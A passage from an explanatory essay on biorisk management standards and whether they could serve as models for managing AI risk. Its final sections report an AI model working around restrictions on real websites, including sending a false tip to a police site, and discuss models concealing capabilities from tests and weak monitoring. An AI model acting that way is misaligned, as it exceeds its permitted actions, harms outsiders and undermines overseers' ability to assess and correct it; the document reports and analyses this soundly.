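The university's laboratories did much better on daily operations than on leadership and checking their own performance. Almost none had audited their biorisk arrangements. CWA 15793 was meant to address organisational weaknesses like these.

A laboratory could score highly and still have a serious gap. The clinical centre scored 84% although it had not appointed a biorisk management adviser, who could have stopped unsafe work, or carried out an internal audit against the standard. Lestari and colleagues counted any score of 50% or more as good and concluded that all eight laboratories complied. A certification auditor would have had to record both omissions as nonconformities.

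The scores also barely differ between laboratories. Six of the centre's eight laboratories worked at BSL-1, one at BSL-2 and one at BSL-3, but all scored between 83.9% and 84.4%. The checklist seems to have measured the paperwork and management they shared more than the hazards of each laboratory's work. Both Indonesian studies also ranked the clauses by the number of unmet items, which makes long clauses look worse. At the clinical centre, performance evaluation ranked among the three widest gaps, with 3 of 23 items unmet, although the much shorter clause on context had the lowest percentage score.

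### One laboratory's route to a certificate

The Armenian laboratory worked to close its gaps from April 2021 to March 2022, in five phases: preparation, planning, implementation, monitoring and improvement. Its staff attended 40 training courses and completed 11 documents, including a biosafety plan, a biorisk assessment method and a procedure for handling nonconformities. They then learned to audit their own system, did so, and corrected the faults they found.

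Bureau Veritas, a commercial certifier, audited the laboratory by video call in two stages. Its auditors spent one day on documents and readiness, then two days on the system in operation. They found a few nonconformities in the first stage, checked the corrections in the second and issued the certificate in 2022. The laboratory passed its first annual audit in 2023.

A programme of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency had helped provide the building and paid for the training, and consultants guided the laboratory from the gap analysis to the audit. The laboratory's parent organisation hesitated at first because of the cost of supplies and repeated audits. Some staff feared extra work, until they realised they already did most of what the standard required and mainly had to do it more systematically and write it down.

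That last observation supports both sides of the old argument. Written procedures make work consistent and remain when an experienced colleague leaves. But if staff were already doing most of the work, the certificate partly rewards documentation, as Roller had feared. The missing risk assessments were a more substantial gap, and completing them probably mattered more than writing many of the new documents.

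The laboratory also received the certificate without meeting every requirement. Danelyan and Tumanyan report that it had not satisfied the clause on staff health and vaccination, because Armenia lacked the necessary legislation. They add that it still needed a single risk assessment method for all staff and clearer definitions of the adviser's and the committee's roles. An outsider relying on the certificate alone would not have known about these weaknesses.

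### The missing accident data

None of these studies compares infections or escapes before and after a laboratory adopted the agreement or ISO 35001, and no such comparison appears to exist elsewhere. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* comes closest to claiming an effect, citing evidence from the COVID-19 pandemic that laboratories with structured risk assessment, incident reporting and continuous improvement were better able to identify and respond to new biosafety threats. That would be a benefit, but it doesn't show that these laboratories had fewer accidents.

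Comparing one laboratory's record before and after certification would prove little, because serious accidents are rare. Suppose a laboratory averages one staff infection every twenty years, and infections occur independently. It would have about a 78% chance of going five years without one, or about 88% if certification halved the risk. Five years without an infection after certification would therefore be weak evidence that it had worked. A hundred such laboratories would have about 25 infections in total over the same five years if certification had no effect, and 12 or 13 if it halved the risk. Researchers could detect that difference much more reliably.

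Researchers would still have to allow for changes in reporting. A laboratory that adopts the standard must record incidents, including near misses, so its count may rise even as the work becomes safer. Researchers would also need a fair comparison group. Laboratories that seek certification tend to already have money, outside help or other management systems, as the Armenian laboratory and the Indonesian clinical centre did, and these advantages could reduce accidents by themselves.

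*Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk of Laboratory Accidents* (2017) called for a US national database of incidents and near misses, modelled on the one for aviation. Serious accidents often follow a series of common mistakes, so recording them would let laboratories act before an accident. The paper also urged research on human error, equipment failure and decontamination, and noted that many institutions were reluctant to share what had gone wrong.

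The risk assessments on which the whole system depends also need these data. For *The Biosafety Research Road Map* (2023), a working group from WHO, the World Organisation for Animal Health and the think tank Chatham House searched the literature on selected pathogens and found critical gaps in the evidence on matters such as infectious doses, routes of infection and disinfection. These gaps matter more under ISO 35001 because laboratories choose their own precautions. Decroly and colleagues criticise the standard for offering little guidance on how to quantify risk or which precautions work.

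Decroly and colleagues want laboratories to have a secure platform for sharing reports of accidents, incidents and near misses. They report first steps towards one in INTERCEPTOR, a project that brings together dozens of high- and maximum-containment laboratories and trains them in ISO 35001. If those laboratories recorded incidents the same way before and after the training, their records could provide the comparison that has been missing since 2008.

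## The standard as a model for managing AI risk, 2023 to 2026

Few people have explicitly proposed using CWA 15793 or ISO 35001 as a model for AI. The main source is Hadshar's July 2023 report for Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, who was paying for case studies of standards in other fields that might be useful for AI. Hadshar surveyed biosafety and biosecurity rules in general. She gave ISO 35001 as her example of a partial move from prescriptive lists to risk-based standards, and mentioned CWA 15793 only in a table, as its forerunner. She did not work out what a similar standard for AI developers would contain.

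For each main finding, Hadshar estimated the probability that she would still believe it after another 40 hours of work, about as long as the whole report had taken her. She gave 90% each to the claims that biological standards are often list-based and that the evidence for them is poor. She gave 85% to the claim that they lack reporting standards, which makes it hard to tell how well they work. Readers cannot check much of her evidence because she kept her interviewees anonymous. One of them, an expert who had helped to set up ISO 35001, was the source of her doubt about how many laboratories had adopted it.

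Other references to the agreement are even less detailed. A 2024 paper on AI-enabled synthetic biology only lists it. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, has proposed requiring laboratories to have biosafety certification before they can access high-risk biological AI models. This proposal applies laboratory standards to the laboratories that use a model, rather than treating the standards as a template for the company that builds it. Such a rule would have to specify whether it required certification of the building or of the management system, and neither would show that a laboratory could keep its access to the model secure.

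### ISO 35001 and ISO/IEC 42001 compared

AI has had its own management-system standard since December 2023. ISO/IEC 42001, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system*, applies to any organisation that provides or uses AI products or services, so a bank that uses a chatbot and the company that trained the chatbot can both seek certification to it.

ISO 35001 and ISO/IEC 42001 have the same seven main clauses, from context to improvement, but differ in their subheadings. The main clauses match because both standards follow ISO's common structure for management systems, so the match does not show that one borrowed from the other. ISO's committee on clinical laboratory testing prepared ISO 35001, and a joint subcommittee on AI prepared ISO/IEC 42001.

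| Clause | ISO 35001 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Separate headings for top management, senior management, committee, adviser and scientific management | One heading for all roles and responsibilities |
| Planning | Identification of hazards and threats, risk assessment, risk mitigation | Risk assessment, risk treatment, impact assessment, planning of changes |
| Support | Adds worker health, behaviour, personnel reliability, information security and suppliers | Common headings only |
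| Operation | Physical security, inventory, decontamination, emergency exercises, transport | Risk assessment, risk treatment and impact assessment again |
| Improvement | Incidents, nonconformity and corrective action | Nonconformity and corrective action |
| Annexes | None | Include 38 control topics with guidance |

The impact assessment is the most useful addition. Standards Australia's *Information technology* (2024), an identical national edition of the AI standard, lists effects on individuals or groups and effects on society as separate topics. ISO 35001 has no similar heading. The AI standard also covers matters with no close laboratory equivalent, such as where training data came from and what a system records in its logs. Its annexes do include incidents, under information for interested parties, and a way for staff to report concerns.

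ISO/IEC 42001 has no heading for personnel reliability, emergency exercises or an adviser with authority to stop work. CWA 15793 requires all three, and ISO 35001 has a heading for each corresponding subject. An AI developer could still introduce them under ISO/IEC 42001's broader clauses on roles, competence and operations, but an auditor checking whether someone can halt a risky training run would have no dedicated clause to cite.

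The AI standard is the more permissive of the two in this respect. ISO/IEC deliberately avoids specific guidance on management processes and expects organisations to combine other frameworks with their own experience. Google Cloud likewise tells customers in *ISO/IEC 42001* that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls".

### Which developers hold certificates

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, obtained a certificate in January 2025 from Schellman, an accredited certification body. Anthropic (2025) described it as independent validation that the company had a comprehensive framework for identifying, assessing and mitigating risks. Neither the announcement, which refers to "our AI management system", nor the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) specifies which models, teams or stages of development the auditors examined.

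Other companies' certificates cover specific products. In December 2024, Google's *HIPAA and additional ISO certifications for the Gemini app* (2024) announced a certificate for the company's chatbot on web and mobile. Google Cloud also lists its cloud platform and Workspace office software as certified. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced a certificate in November 2024 for four services: Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models, the workplace assistant Q Business, and two tools that extract text from documents and speech. AWS passed its first follow-up audit a year later with no findings. A product's certificate does not necessarily cover the research group that trains the underlying model, which may do some of the most dangerous work.

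It is less clear whether OpenAI has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated in July, lists security and privacy audits of its enterprise products but not ISO/IEC 42001, and its *Trust Portal* does not mention the standard either. However, StackPosture, a third-party tracker, recorded a certificate for OpenAI as verified in June 2026. OpenAI's own pages are better evidence, although the omission does not prove that it has no certificate.

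### The case for borrowing from laboratories

A management system can operate before anyone has a complete list of hazards. One of Hadshar's interviewees thought lists particularly unsuitable for biology because researchers can make new structures, and AI will help them make more. Similarly, an AI developer's list of dangerous capabilities leaves out those nobody has seen yet. Under rules like those in CWA 15793, a developer would reassess the risk whenever it gave a model new tools, changed how it trained the model or saw something unexpected. Laboratories already plan for organisms that prove more virulent than expected, and developers need much the same planning for models that prove more capable than expected.

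But a procedure for assessing new hazards does not help people who fail to recognise those hazards. In a reply to Hadshar's forum post, a reader familiar with chemical-engineering safety pointed out that engineers can draw on many past accidents, published guides and experienced reviewers. AI developers have far less of this, so they would have to do more of the analysis from first principles.

CWA 15793 also makes senior managers responsible for biorisk. An expert involved in ISO 35001 told Hadshar that biosafety was poorly integrated with senior management and that the standard was partly an attempt to change this. AI developers also need to involve senior managers in managing risk, because executives decide when to release a model and how much to spend on testing it. CWA 15793 requires top management to promise in writing to put biorisk ahead of deadlines and budgets. An equivalent promise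 at an AI company would give a worried employee something to cite, though it would be as hard to enforce as the original.

Hadshar was 80% confident that voluntary standards may spread across borders more easily than regulation, because legal systems differ and legislation is slow. ISO/IEC 42001 has spread quickly. Australia adopted it unchanged within three months, and the Slovenian edition, SIST's *Information technology* (2026), has the status of a European standard, which CWA 15793 never had.

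Adopting a standard, however, costs less than getting people to comply with it. According to one of Hadshar's interviewees, biosafety compliance is high internationally partly because Canada and the United States paid for regional biosafety associations to keep more people from acquiring dangerous organisms. Canadian specialists even helped Russia train biosafety instructors in 2008. Rivalry between governments therefore need not prevent similar help with AI, but someone would have to fund it.

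Hadshar's best precedent for voluntary compliance by companies is the 1976 US guidelines on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. The guidelines bound only researchers with federal funding. Paul Berg, an organiser of the scientific conference that led to them, believed that companies nevertheless followed them more closely than most universities did. Companies had more money for safety and more to fear from lawsuits and angry neighbours. Berg's view is one participant's opinion, and Hadshar was only 60% confident in the general claim that voluntary compliance may sometimes exceed mandatory compliance.

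Hadshar was 70% confident that voluntary rules had prevented regulation in at least one case, citing the recombinant DNA guidelines. That turned out well because the research proved less dangerous than scientists had feared, and officials gradually relaxed the rules. We can't tell from this case how voluntary rules would have performed if the fears had been right. If AI is as dangerous as some of its developers believe, a voluntary standard that delayed legislation could do harm.

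### Objections to the transfer

Under ISO 35001, organisations set their own risk criteria and assess themselves against them. A laboratory therefore decides how much risk its neighbours must accept, and an AI company doing the same would be deciding for people in most countries.

One answer is to let a regulator set the limit and the company choose how to stay below it. That would keep most of the flexibility, but neither standard contains a limit set by a regulator. It would also require measuring the risk well enough to compare it with the limit. Laboratories already struggle to do this, and a risk matrix would not improve an uncertain estimate about AI.

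A related complaint is that auditors examine procedures and not results. EY CertifyPoint (2026), which certifies Google's quality management, says on the certificate that it does not express "any form of assurance on the performance of the organization", explaining that auditors examine only samples. The certificate is for a different standard, but the limitation applies to certification of management systems generally.

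Defenders can reply that bad procedures do cause accidents, and that an auditor can find out whether anyone investigated the last accident. But such audits require capable auditors. An interviewee told Hadshar that American biosafety inspections tend to fall back on checklists, although the underlying standards are risk-based, because the inspectors lack the expertise for the more consultative approach used in Britain and Canada. An auditor judging whether an AI company's tests are good enough would need to know a great deal about AI models, and AI companies also want to hire people with that knowledge.

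The most serious objection is that AI models are a different kind of hazard from pathogens. A laboratory can count its vials, keep its stocks small and check that a disinfectant kills the organism. Software can be copied perfectly, so holding fewer copies gives little protection once one has leaked, and nobody can remove every leaked copy from the internet. AI models are also harder to characterise. ISO/IEC notes that systems that keep learning change their behaviour during use, and even a model that has stopped learning may behave differently in tests than with customers.

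This objection applies fully to models that anyone can download. A company that runs a model only on its own servers can still restrict access, monitor how people use it and switch the model off. The agreement's clause on information security is its closest parallel to protecting the files that make up a model, though those files are far more valuable and the people trying to steal them are probably more determined.

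### Safety levels and binding rules

AI developers have borrowed more openly from an older part of biosafety, the biosafety levels used in American laboratories. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) introduced AI safety levels loosely modelled on them. Level 2 was for models with early signs of dangerous capabilities, such as giving bioweapon instructions that were too unreliable to be of much use. Level 3 was for models that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, compared with a search engine or textbook, or that could act autonomously to a limited degree. Higher levels required stronger protection against theft and misuse.

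Outsiders can check levels more easily than a promise to manage risk well. If a company has announced which safeguards go with which capability, critics can ask whether those safeguards are in place. The weak point is the test that decides the level, because a model would be placed at the wrong level if it concealed a capability or testers missed one. A company that sets its own levels can also change them.

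AI safety levels resemble biosafety levels less than the name suggests. An AI safety level starts from what the model can do, so it is closer to a risk group with precautions attached. Biosafety guidance has moved away from linking precautions automatically to risk groups. The procedure matters for AI too, because a model answering questions in a closed test presents different risks from the same model operating a web browser.

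Levels and management systems can work together, as they can in laboratories. Anthropic presented its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as building on its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The levels could specify the precautions for a given capability, and the management system could make someone responsible for maintaining them and for reassessing the work when it changed.

Neither arrangement binds a company that declines to join. Hadshar gives the extreme example of a rich person in the United States who could legally build a dangerous flu virus in a basement, provided the purpose was peaceful. The select agent rules do bind those who hold the listed organisms, and an interviewee suggested that this was feasible partly because the federal government has authority over national security. Advocates of binding AI rules could make the same argument.

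They would also inherit some of the drawbacks. Some scientists argue that the restrictions on listed organisms make it harder to develop treatments, and a dangerous organism is more likely to be listed if it has no treatment. Strict controls on dangerous AI models could similarly keep out independent researchers who want to make them safer. A sensible law would need to exempt that research, with conditions on how the researchers handle the models.

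### Applying the clauses to an AI incident

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which Anthropic published on 9 October 2026, describes unintended actions Claude took on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

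Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) and The Business Times's *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (2026) cover the same case from July. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

CWA 15793 does not apply to AI companies, so comparing these events with its clauses is the writer's analysis, not an audit finding. The analysis treats the AI model as the hazard, in place of the organism or toxin.

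The false tip would count as an incident even though it apparently did no lasting damage, so the company would have to record it, analyse it and learn from it (4.5.4.1). Anthropic did at least part of this by investigating and publishing the cases, and publication went further than the clause requires.

The delay is a bigger problem for the agreement than for the company, because CWA 15793 sets no deadline for detecting an incident or for telling the people it affects. The police would presumably be among the "other relevant parties" who should receive relevant information (4.4.3), but an auditor could not record a nonconformity merely because the police had waited two months for it. An AI standard modelled on the agreement would need a time limit to address this complaint.

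Suspending internet access fits the requirement to control a faulty situation before it causes further trouble (4.5.4.2). Corrective action is more demanding because it must remove the cause (4.5.4.3). There are at least two plausible causes: the tests could reach real websites, and the model tended to get around restrictions. The suspension addresses the first only while it lasts and does not address the second. That most of the cases followed the same pattern suggests that the second matters. An auditor would also want to know what had changed for internal use outside evaluations, where some of the actions occurred and which the suspension did not cover.

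Risk assessment might have helped earlier. The agreement's notes recommend a new assessment when work changes, and giving a model access to live websites is a substantial change. An assessor could have asked whether an imitation website would serve the same purpose, since the hierarchy of controls favours such substitutions. An imitation might not always have been enough, because some tests need the unpredictability of the real internet.

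Anthropic had obtained its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate eighteen months before the July case, so the certificate was no assurance that Claude's tests could not affect outsiders. The case does not show that the certificate was undeserved, because a certified organisation can have incidents and the announcement did not specify whether the certificate covered internal evaluations.

### An outside review of the evidence

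METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* in October 2026. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which models pursue aims their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that this was right, but it attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training.

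A risk assessment may follow the required steps and reach a correct conclusion but still give too much credit to the controls, and a laboratory auditor could easily miss that error. For example, a team might credit its ventilated cabinet for a lack of infections when the organism had been too weak to infect anyone. The error would matter as soon as the team began work with a stronger strain. It would matter in AI too, because developers release stronger models several times a year.

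METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. It had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, and these led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than a reviewer would judge from the public evidence alone.

The agreement's provisions for independence would not guarantee a review like this, because the committee, adviser and auditors may all work for the same organisation, and a certifier checks only whether that organisation conforms to the agreement. A developer using the agreement as a model would therefore have to add a requirement that outside specialists see the confidential evidence and judge whether it supports the company's conclusions.
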